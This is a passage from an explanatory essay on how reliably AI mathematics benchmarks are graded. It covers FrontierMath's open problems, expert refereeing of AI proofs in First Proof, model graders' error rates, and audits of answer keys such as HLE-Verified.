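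If the question asks what the trial will report, the reference answers are correct, but knowledge of the drugs can raise a score no higher than 87.5%. If it asks whether the drug works, and the question writer takes the answer from the trial, 12.5% of the reference answers are wrong. Larger or repeated trials would reduce the noise but cost more and take longer.

### Computing the answer twice

When the answer is a number, the author can have a second person write a separate program to compute it, or can check the general formula against brute-force counts of small cases.

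FrontierMath's public Artin problem concerns the fraction of primes for which the order of 2 is greater than the order of 3. The sample solution in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* derives this fraction from elaborate formulas and assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but a program can check the result without any of that theory by counting primes. Of the 13 primes from 5 to 47, four qualify (11, 13, 37 and 41), which is 31%. There are about 50 million primes below a billion, and if they behave like a random sample, the fraction that qualify should be within about 0.0001 of the true value. That is accurate enough to expose a missing factor of two, but not an error in the sixth decimal place.

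Small cases can also agree with a wrong formula. When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the greatest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. An author who counted only the first five cases could easily conclude that the number doubles every time. Agreement with small cases is more convincing if the author derived the formula before counting, because the counts could then have contradicted it.

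Two programs can also agree on a wrong answer if both programmers misread the question in the same way or use the same faulty library. In the physics question about interacting spins, two programmers who chose different conventions would have got different energies and discovered the ambiguity, but if both had chosen the same convention, they would have missed it.

Agreement to many digits does not prove that a formula is exact. The Ramanujan Machine, a project that searches by computer for formulas involving constants such as π, has published a list of formulas as a challenge for AI systems. Anyone can compare the two sides of a formula to as many digits as they like, but some of the formulas have no known proof. The project has proofs of others, which it released only in encrypted form at first so that models couldn't copy them. Numerical agreement is enough for a question that asks for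 the first 20 digits, but not for one that asks whether the two sides are exactly equal.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

In January 2026 Epoch AI released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 unsolved problems. Working mathematicians proposed them from their own research and estimated how many people had seriously attempted each one, with estimates ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it. These guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, and many contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

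By the end of July the benchmark had 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, an editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviewed the proposals for importance and sorted them into four grades. Even in the lowest grade, a problem must be at least ten years old, and two independent teams must have worked on it.

Contributors write the checking programs, which Epoch AI calls verifiers, and Epoch AI also asks them for test cases. An unsolved problem has no known solution to test its verifier on, so Epoch AI uses a related problem that mathematicians have solved. One unsolved problem is to find a polynomial whose roots have a pattern of symmetries called M₂₃. The warm-up in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* is to find one for the smaller pattern M₂₂, for which polynomials are known.

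Some verifiers provide strong evidence but no proof. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the solver submits an algorithm. The verifier runs it on selected numbers that are too large for blind search and have no known construction. An algorithm could pass and still fail on other numbers.

Four of the problems have since had solutions:

- The first solution by AI, in March 2026, settled a conjecture about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Brian told Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, that he had considered the same approach but thought it hard to work out. Several other models later solved the problem too.
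- In July, David Roe and David Turturean completed a proof for a problem about the symmetries of equations over the 2-adic numbers, an alternative number system. AI systems had already produced answers that passed the verifier. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* called those answers likely to be correct but noted that passing fell short of a full proof. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved only after the mathematicians had written one, as High Learning Rate's *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026) reported.
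- In August, a team found a polynomial for M₂₃.
- The same month, three people at Anthropic working with Claude found the Hadamard matrix with 668 rows.

A certificate settles whether the mathematics is right, but the benchmark is also meant to establish whether AI can solve the problems. The M₂₃ team had used AI, and one member said that nobody could clearly separate the human and machine contributions. Epoch AI first credited the solution to humans. It provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label because several problems fitted neither category. All of these decisions rely on what the solvers report.

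A correct matrix also doesn't show how much new thinking went into finding it. In a blog post about the result, Nechita guessed that it took some new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and software that kept improving an approximate solution until it was exact.

Epoch AI has also had to correct the benchmark, removing five problems between March and September for reasons other than a valid solution. It removed two because it decided that the verifier would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One of these, *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one*, concerns knots that come undone if one strand passes through another once. It removed a third because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough for the verifier existed. The other two turned out not to be important enough, and one of them was the hypergraph problem that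 AI had solved first.

Three of the five removals therefore came from the effort to make answers checkable. These faults could have led the benchmark to miss a correct solution, while the wrong reference answers in HLE and the older FrontierMath sets also give credit for mistakes.

Some of the remaining problems may be impossible. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the 50 problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept. If a model solves none of the remaining problems, it may be because none of them can be solved, and Litt points out that nobody will know when the benchmark has reached that point. Epoch AI also retires each problem once someone solves it, because a later solution would not be a new discovery. It therefore reports which problems AI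 has solved and gives no percentage scores for individual systems.

### Does easy checking narrow the test too much?

A certificate suits a claim that something exists, but rarely a claim that something is true in every case. Romik notes in the board's commentary for Epoch AI that the benchmark could have included disproving the Riemann hypothesis as a problem, because a program could check a zero off the critical line, but could not have included proving it.

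Counts of recent results give a rough idea of how much this excludes. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that counterexamples settled 78 of the 372 open problems (21%) in OpenAI's October release. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) looks at the 300 open problems that mathematicians write about most, and puts explicit counterexamples at about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those by people over the past decade.

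Counterexamples and certificates only partly overlap. Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is an operator on an infinite-dimensional space, so no program can test it by running through its entries. The Hadamard matrix is easy for a program to check, but it is not a counterexample to anything. A benchmark of certificates probably still leaves out most of what mathematicians do, including building new theories.

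That matters more because there is good reason to doubt that models good at these problems are also good at the rest. A model that can run the test itself can try thousands of candidates and keep whatever passes, and the knot problem comes with the software for doing so. A model writing a long proof has no such test to run. In July 2026 Romik expected that for at least a year AI's breakthroughs would be fairly short and would lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects.

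By December this forecast looked wrong. AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis at enormous length, and Binder's figures show that counterexamples were no more common among AI's solutions than among people's. Those figures cover only the problems that AI solved, so the models could still be better at problems a counterexample can settle if the companies gave them relatively few of that kind. But the evidence no longer supports the view that success on checkable problems is a separate talent with little bearing on other mathematics.

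Defenders of these designs can also reply that a few certain answers are more useful than many doubtful ones. That depends on the numbers and the purpose. Suppose a model scores 60% on 1,000 questions, that between 11% and 20% of the reference answers are wrong, and that the model never gives one of those wrong answers. Allowing for sampling error as well, its accuracy on the questions with correct reference answers is between about 64% and 79%. With 50 questions whose answers are certain, a score of 70% has a margin of error of 13 points either way, which is a wider range. It takes about 150 certain questions to get a range as narrow as the one from the 1,000 doubtful questions.

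The larger test can therefore estimate an average better even with a poor answer key, and it may also cover more of the subject. If the 150 questions with certain answers all ask for constructions, they give a precise score for constructions but don't measure the rest of mathematics.

The reply is much stronger when one success is enough to answer the question, as when asking whether AI can solve a problem that had defeated specialists for decades. For that question, the 668-row matrix is better evidence than any score on HLE. Bloom regards the benchmark as a complement to lists of conjectures that require Lean proofs, partly because it lets a model show mathematical ability without also having to formalise its argument. But most of the results in OpenAI's October release are general proofs. No program can test their conclusions directly, so someone has to judge the argument.

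## Who can grade an answer when there is no reference answer?

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems before the October release and published results on 372 of them. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. The other 216 or so rest on written arguments that somebody has to read. OpenAI withdrew three proofs, and another 14 needed repairs within four days of the release. An answer key would not help much in finding such faults, because a flawed proof can still reach a true conclusion.

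### First Proof's informal round

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own unpublished research. In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten questions, most of them from lemmas in larger works. The contributors had solved each one in about five pages or less and kept the solutions off the internet. They then posted encrypted solutions and made them readable about a week later.

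A question like this can have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so a response that looks nothing like the contributor's solution may still be right. Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that a human expert had to grade the responses, but they set no formal grading scheme. Anyone could take part, and mathematicians discussed the results on a message board.

Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reported that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten questions. But the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet, and could not always tell how much mathematicians had helped the AI. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, reported two AI solutions of their own that were still under audit after the challenge ended.

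Other benchmarks are designed to reduce how much experts have to read. IMProofBench is a private collection of research-level proof problems. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a program can mark some subquestions, but human experts still have to verify the full proof. A wrong answer to a subquestion is an easily checked sign that the proof has gone wrong, but the argument connecting the answers can be unsound even when all of them are right.

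*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) ruled out proofs as answers. Each of its 100 research-level questions has a short, unique answer, and two language models judge whether a response matches it. Contributors also had to write out a worked solution, which the graders never used. In several cases, writing it exposed a mistake in the contributor's own answer, so a written argument can reveal errors that the answer alone does not, even to the person who wrote the question.

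### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

For the next round, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. They gave ten new problems to four AI systems, which had 24 hours and no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, software that calls AI models many times to break up a problem and check the work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and Moonshot, from UCLA, both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

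Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without having to review the correction. Bad writing and missing citations could not push a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions". The editors read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict, with the top two grades counting as a pass:

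| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 5 of 10 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, and Momus's developers said faults had corrupted its run. In all, 17 of the 39 solutions passed (44%).

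The referees seem to have agreed well about which solutions failed. Abouzaid and colleagues give no overall disagreement rate, but we can estimate one from a later study of model graders, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026). Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues left out one error-ridden system, presumably Momus, and kept only the solutions on which all the referees agreed: 13 flawed proofs and three essentially flawless ones. The editors had failed exactly 13 solutions from the other three systems, so the referees were probably unanimous that each of those 13 had a serious flaw.

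The referees differed more over the finer grades. The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless, so at least one referee must have asked for revisions to two of them. The referees of another solution debated whether it deserved major revisions or rejection, both of which counted as failing.

This agreement calls for some caution because the referees met in person for two days and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, though they were told to make their own judgements. Their reports also compare the AI solutions with the contributors' own, and one referee was evidently the mathematician who had set the problem. Someone grading a proof of an open problem would have no correct solution to compare it with.

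### What the referees had to notice

The AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. Sometimes they justified the hardest step by "standard arguments", and sometimes they cited a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

In a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed. In a problem about random processes, the same model cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a negligible set. That difference was the whole difficulty of the problem, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

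The referees also had to recognise correct arguments that nobody had expected. ProofCouncil solved the problem about random processes in a new way and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. One combinatorics problem was to interpret certain coefficients in terms of objects that can be counted. Three systems gave interpretations that differed from each other and from the contributors', and all three passed, although a grader who only checked for a match with the contributors' answer would have failed them.

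One problem, which had no known complete answer, was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality always holds. The contributors could prove it for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and thought it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for *p* = 1/k, for any positive whole number k, and for *p* = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees passed this partial answer because the mathematics was correct and new, so they were judging whether it was complete enough as well as whether it was right.

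Thirty referees spent two days checking 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten for $117. Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions are to check.

### Penalising wrong proofs

A developer loses nothing by submitting a doubtful proof if a wrong one scores the same as a blank page. For the October 2026 round, First Proof (2026) therefore introduced negative marks. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) also separated correctness from exposition and attribution. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for no submission, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Thirty experts again did the grading:

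| System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 problems |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

If a right proof scored 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit a proof only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege, which Anthropic provided, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, a success rate of 60% on the proofs it submitted, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra. Siege may have been poor at judging its own work or had fewer good proofs to choose from.

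GPT-6 Astra had answered 91 of the 100 Leipzig questions correctly a few days earlier. The gap between 91% and 70% doesn't measure how much harder it is to give a proof than an answer, because the two sets are too different and the October set is too small. But a developer who knew only the 91% figure could easily overestimate how many of the model's arguments a referee would accept.

*Continual Graph Memory* also describes a test of its own system on the October problems, in which a second language model compared the results with the published answers. The paper calls these grades comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs, so they are not equivalent to the referees' scores on the same problems.

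### Models as graders

Developers increasingly use models to grade proofs because so few people can do it. A model grader can pass a flawed proof (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open ones.

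The proofs were AI-written solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They came from three collections that human experts had graded. Where the experts graded from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. Naik and colleagues reported balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of correct proofs that a grader accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects, so a grader that accepts every proof scores 50%.

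The models scored between 76.6% and 87.7%, so even the best model's false acceptance and false rejection rates averaged about 12%. The smaller models were at most about 10 points behind, mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average than the leading models', while the false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

Smaller models were also up to 25% less consistent when they graded the same proof three times.

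When the models accepted a flawed proof, they often either repeated its faulty reasoning and approved it, or identified a missing step and credited the proof with a justification they had made up. Human experts can make the second mistake too, because they fill in gaps out of habit.

The instructions made a large difference. A prompt that required a strict check of every step brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but partly by making them reject correct proofs too. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

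Naik and colleagues then had an AI agent search for a set of prompts that looked for errors in different ways. One told the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial, which put the habit of filling gaps to good use. With 12 such prompts, a mid-sized open model found 137 of 140 errors, although the strictest single prompt found only 108. (Another model had identified the errors with the help of correct solutions, and the researchers checked 15 of its annotations.)

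Rejecting a proof whenever any of these prompts finds a fault would also fail many correct proofs, because individual prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The final version collected 12 verdicts and accepted a proof if at least eight were favourable. This raised the balanced accuracy of the smaller models by up to 9.1% and brought some of them level with the leading models.

### Grading harder proofs

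Results from school contests may not carry over to research. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs. For university-level proofs, *QEDBench* (2026) compared model graders with more than 1,000 hours of human evaluation and found that several were too generous, with average inflation ranging from 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

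Barkallah and colleagues used the First Proof referees' reports to test graders on research-level work. The referees had identified 24 distinct errors in the study's 16 proofs. GPT-5.5, reading each proof directly and with access to web search, found about 13 of them (54%). About a quarter of its objections matched no error the referees had reported.

They also tried a method that makes each act of checking smaller:

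1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument.
2. The model checks each module separately, taking for granted the earlier results that the module uses.
3. Another call to the model collects the objections and decides which ones are serious.

This method found 66% of the errors with about the same share of false alarms. It works partly because a model that reads one module at a time can compare what an earlier result established with what a later step assumes. In one contest proof, the earlier result was that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, and the method caught the error.

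These figures come from a very small test. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, which is too few to estimate a false rejection rate. A grader can also miss one error and still reject the proof because of another. GPT-5.5 was checking solutions that came mainly from a version of the same model, so both may have overlooked some of the same errors. GPT-5.5 also helped compile the list of errors and decide which objections matched the list.

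A larger test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed errors. After eight attempts by a smaller model, both methods still missed about 40% of the known errors.

### When most submitted proofs are wrong

How far to trust an accepted proof depends on how many of the submitted proofs were right to begin with. Suppose that 1,000 proofs arrive and 5% are right. A grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones:

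| | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 47.5 |
| Wrong | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 142.5 |

Only a third of the accepted proofs are right (47.5 out of 142.5), although the grader makes few mistakes of either kind. If 44% of the submissions were right, as in First Proof's June round, 88% of the proofs the same grader accepted would be right.

Low rates of correct answers are realistic for open problems. OpenAI's 372 results cover about 9% of the 4,000 problems it gave its model. If the model had written a plausible proof for every problem and only 372 were right, this grader would have accepted about 353 right proofs and 363 wrong ones.

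Running the grader twice and requiring it to accept both times helps only if the second reading can catch errors the first one missed. If the grader's mistakes were independent, it would accept only 1% of the wrong proofs and still accept about 90% of the right ones, so 83% of the accepted proofs would be right when 5% of submissions are. But in Barkallah and colleagues' test on the First Proof solutions, repeated direct readings found hardly any additional errors, which suggests that most of the grader's misses were not random. For 95% of the accepted proofs to be right at the same 5% base rate, the grader could accept only about one in 380 wrong proofs.

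Accepting a wrong proof and rejecting a correct one have different consequences, depending on how the grade is used. If mathematicians rely on accepted proofs without reading them, a false acceptance is worse, because other work may build on a false theorem. A false rejection delays a result that its author can usually defend or submit again. If developers use the grades to train a model, false acceptances reward it for writing wrong proofs that look convincing.

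False rejections matter more when the grader only decides which proofs an expert will read. In the example, the expert reads about 143 proofs instead of 1,000, and each false acceptance adds some reading time. A false rejection means that nobody reads a correct proof. A lenient grader is therefore better for screening and a strict one for final approval.

Someone who relies on a panel of model graders also needs to know why each one rejected a proof. In an example from *Viva La Vida* (2026), two of three graders found fault with a proof, while the third failed because of a technical error. The software recorded the error as a rejection, so the result looked unanimous. Recording errors as rejections is a sensible precaution against false acceptances, and this proof was wrong. But the same kind of error could cause a correct proof to be rejected, and the stored verdicts would not show that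 one grader had never assessed it.

### Is judging easier than solving?

People often assume that checking a proof is easier than finding one, and First Proof provides some support for this. One of its June problems, in lattice theory, had taken the two contributors four or five months of serious effort, but three referees confirmed two correct AI solutions during the grading round. Naik and colleagues' results also support the assumption, since small models graded contest proofs nearly as well as much larger models that are far better at solving such problems.

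ProofCouncil's results are weaker evidence. It checks and revises its work, and in October it solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. But it also called several other models and cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra, so the extra attempts may have helped more than the checking. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than the model did alone.

Judging a proof is less of a shortcut when the proof leaves out its hardest step, because the referees may have to prove that step themselves. ProofCouncil's June solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence) relied on a "fact" that it attributed to the literature. It cited two sources, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They found some ideas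 but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work.

Another rejected solution depended on a lemma that it credited to papers that did not contain it. A slightly weaker version of the lemma would have been a form of an open conjecture, so nobody could have decided whether the lemma was true just by reading carefully.

However, the referees could reject both solutions without deciding whether the claims were true, because the arguments failed to establish them. A grader needs to find only one unjustified step to reject a proof, but must be satisfied with every step to accept it. A grader can therefore reliably reject flawed proofs of theorems that it could never prove, provided that it does not supply the missing arguments itself. The models in Naik and colleagues' study often did supply them.

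The writer of a proof can also make it easier to judge. Even ProofCouncil, the best system in October, received negative average scores for exposition on a third of its solutions. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs in separate modules from the start, with every assumption stated. They expect writing this way to be much easier for a model than finding a correct proof, but they have not yet tried it.

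## Can AI models find the errors in answer keys?

AI models can check every item in a benchmark within minutes, which no panel of experts has time to do. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (April 2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues had five models audit 50 bioinformatics tasks, each with instructions, an official solution program and grading rules. The whole audit took under 12 minutes and cost less than $15. Experts had already found 24 faults in these tasks. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and the five together identified 20.

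All five models also caught a fault that the experts had missed. One official program silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. Tu and colleagues suspect that the omission looked natural to people who knew the scientific reason for it.

However, 272 of the models' reports matched nothing the experts had found. Most were minor or debatable, and only 24 looked like strong candidates for real faults. The researchers merged the duplicates among these 24, which left five separate problems.

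A model can find a dropped sample by comparing two files, but it usually has to solve a research-level question to find that the key's answer is wrong.

### How HLE-Verified checked 2,500 items

Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, combined experts and models to audit the whole of HLE, and released the result as HLE-Verified in February 2026. They worked in stages:

1. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and worked solution separately.
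2. Several leading models attempted each question eight times without seeing the key, and a model compared their answers with it.
3. Internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted an item unchanged only if they found no problem with the question or the answer.
4. If an item looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and models suggested others.
5. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals, and models checked that the new question, answer and solution were consistent.

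The reviewers kept 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. They tried to repair items only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could judge correctness reliably.

The 1,143 revised items make up 46% of HLE, but not all of them had wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, and others fixed notation in the question. In computer science, 95% of the defects in question texts were errors of notation, formatting or terminology.

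The subjects also differed in how often the reviewers could reach a verdict. Among the items that did not pass the first stage, the reviewers judged 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be wrong. They could not decide on most such answers in physics, engineering and the humanities, so a low count of proven errors in those subjects is weak evidence that the answers are good. In physics, for instance, the specialists in the Yale-led audit found many faults in HLE's questions.

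### What the revision did to scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. Scores rose by about 8 to 12 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had changed:

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
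| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These gains give a rough estimate of how many questions or answers changed. If a model's score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, its overall gain equals its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the test. Dividing the first gain by the second gives a share of 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95/38.04), and the figure is the same for four of the other models. 26% of all 2,500 questions would be about 650, far fewer than 1,143. This estimate includes questions whose wording changed but whose answer did not, so it isn't a count of wrong answers.

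Grok 4.1 Fast also did better on the corrected questions, getting 43% of them right, compared with about 24% of the unchanged ones by the same arithmetic. One likely reason is that some easy questions had passed HLE's difficulty filter only because their reference answers were wrong. The unchanged questions also include many of the uncertain items, some of which must still have wrong answers.

A more worrying possibility is that the revisers moved the key towards the answers models tended to give. The models that proposed repairs could see the official answer and earlier models' responses, so their proposals were not independent of either. Experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues explicitly did not treat agreement among models as proof. But the scores alone can't show how much each explanation contributed.

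Evidence from the models' stated confidence has the same weakness. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. The model had often been confident in answers that were wrong under the old key and right under the new one. The drop supports the corrections if the experts reached them independently, but calibration error would also fall if the experts had deferred to confident models.

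Alibaba's Qwen team helped produce HLE-Verified, which Zhai and colleagues then used to score a Qwen model. The results show no sign of favouritism. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, near the bottom of the range, and no model overtook another. The revision did break a tie between Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.5, in Claude's favour.

### Suspicious patterns across many models

It is possible to look for faulty items without solving or even reading them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* uses only a table of which models the grader marked right on which questions. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, so a question that shows the opposite pattern is suspect:

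| Model | Score on the whole test | Question X | Question Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | right | wrong |
| B | 80% | right | wrong |
| C | 70% | right | wrong |
| D | 60% | wrong | right |
| E | 50% | wrong | right |

If "right" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0, the correlation between a model's result on a question and its total score is +0.87 for question X and −0.87 for question Y. Perhaps Y has a wrong reference answer that the weaker models matched by guessing or by making the same mistake as the question's author.

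The Stanford researchers behind the method also used two measures of how well the results on one question correlate with the results on the others. If a single underlying ability explains all the scores, none of these correlations should be negative. For each of nine benchmarks, they picked the 50 questions with the most suspicious correlations, and reviewers checked them by hand. In the best case, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%). On the arithmetic test GSM8K, they found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed.

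The method needs results from many different models. The researchers recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations.

A sound question can also produce a negative correlation if it needs a skill that the generally stronger models lack. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that weak models may also guess at random while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong option. The results then look the same as when the key is wrong.

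Land and Bikel developed a more elaborate version using 114 models and about 21,000 items. They fitted two curves to each item's results, one assuming that a sufficiently able model would always match the key and the other that it never would. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. They checked the 200 most suspicious items and found that 95% had a wrong label. Simply ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

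Their check relied on GPT-5.4, which compared the judgements of several strong models, so the 95% figure partly measures how often strong models agree. For GPQA Diamond, Land and Bikel assumed that every reference answer was right, because the questions were too hard to settle without specialists. The precision figures are therefore weak evidence about errors in expert-level keys.

Flags can be much less accurate when they require only half the models to agree. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity tests that flagged a question when at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. An automated check of about 1,000 flagged questions found the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%.

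Near-unanimity among models is stronger evidence of an error in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports seven questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. Six of the seven had a wrong reference answer or more than one correct option. Such cases are rare. On most of the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, the models did not all choose the same answer.

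Correlations are least useful on the hardest questions. If every model fails a question, the results don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. HLE's filter selected for questions that all the models it used had failed. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 items on which the models all gave the same answer, and separately examine the ones that every model missed.

### Errors that models share with the key

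Most of these methods flag answers where the models disagree with the key. If auditors check only those answers, the audit becomes circular, because the outputs of the models being scored determine which answers the auditors check.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 150 of which have wrong reference answers, and a model takes it with these results:

| | Model agrees with the key | Model disagrees with the key |
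|---|---|---|
| Key right | 600 | 250 |
| Key wrong | 30 | 120 |

The model matches the key on 630 of 1,000 questions, so its score is 63%. Auditors then examine the 370 disagreements, make no mistakes, and correct all 120 of the key's wrong answers among them. If the model had answered 90 of those 120 questions correctly, its score rises to 72%.

But the model has answered only 690 questions correctly (the 600 in the top left and the 90 just corrected), so its true accuracy is 69%. The original key understated that accuracy by six points. The audited key overstates it by three, because the 30 errors that the model shares with the key are still marked correct.

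This kind of audit can't lower the model's score, since it examines only questions on which the model was marked wrong. When auditors wrongly side with the model, its score rises further. If fluent but wrong arguments persuade them to do so on 20 of the 250 questions where the key was right, the score reaches 74% and the "corrected" key has 50 wrong answers. A rise in scores after an audit, such as the one after FrontierMath's AI-assisted review, is therefore weak evidence that the corrections were right.

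HLE-Verified avoided the simplest form of this problem because experts screened every item, including those on which the models matched the answer key. Still, reviewers have less reason to keep checking an item when they see that several models agree with the key.

Models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

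A vote among many models doesn't remove these errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the majority often outvoted it.

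### Safeguards

One protection is blind re-solving, in which the auditor answers the question before seeing the reference answer or anyone else's response, as GPQA's experts did. HLE-Verified had models re-solve questions blind at the first stage, but not when they proposed repairs.

Auditors should also check a random sample of the questions on which the models agree with the key. In the example above, 30 of the 630 agreements are wrong, so a random 100 would contain about five errors. Finding five would suggest a total of about 30, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 70. Auditors can use this estimate to decide whether to check the rest, since the sample will miss most of the shared errors.

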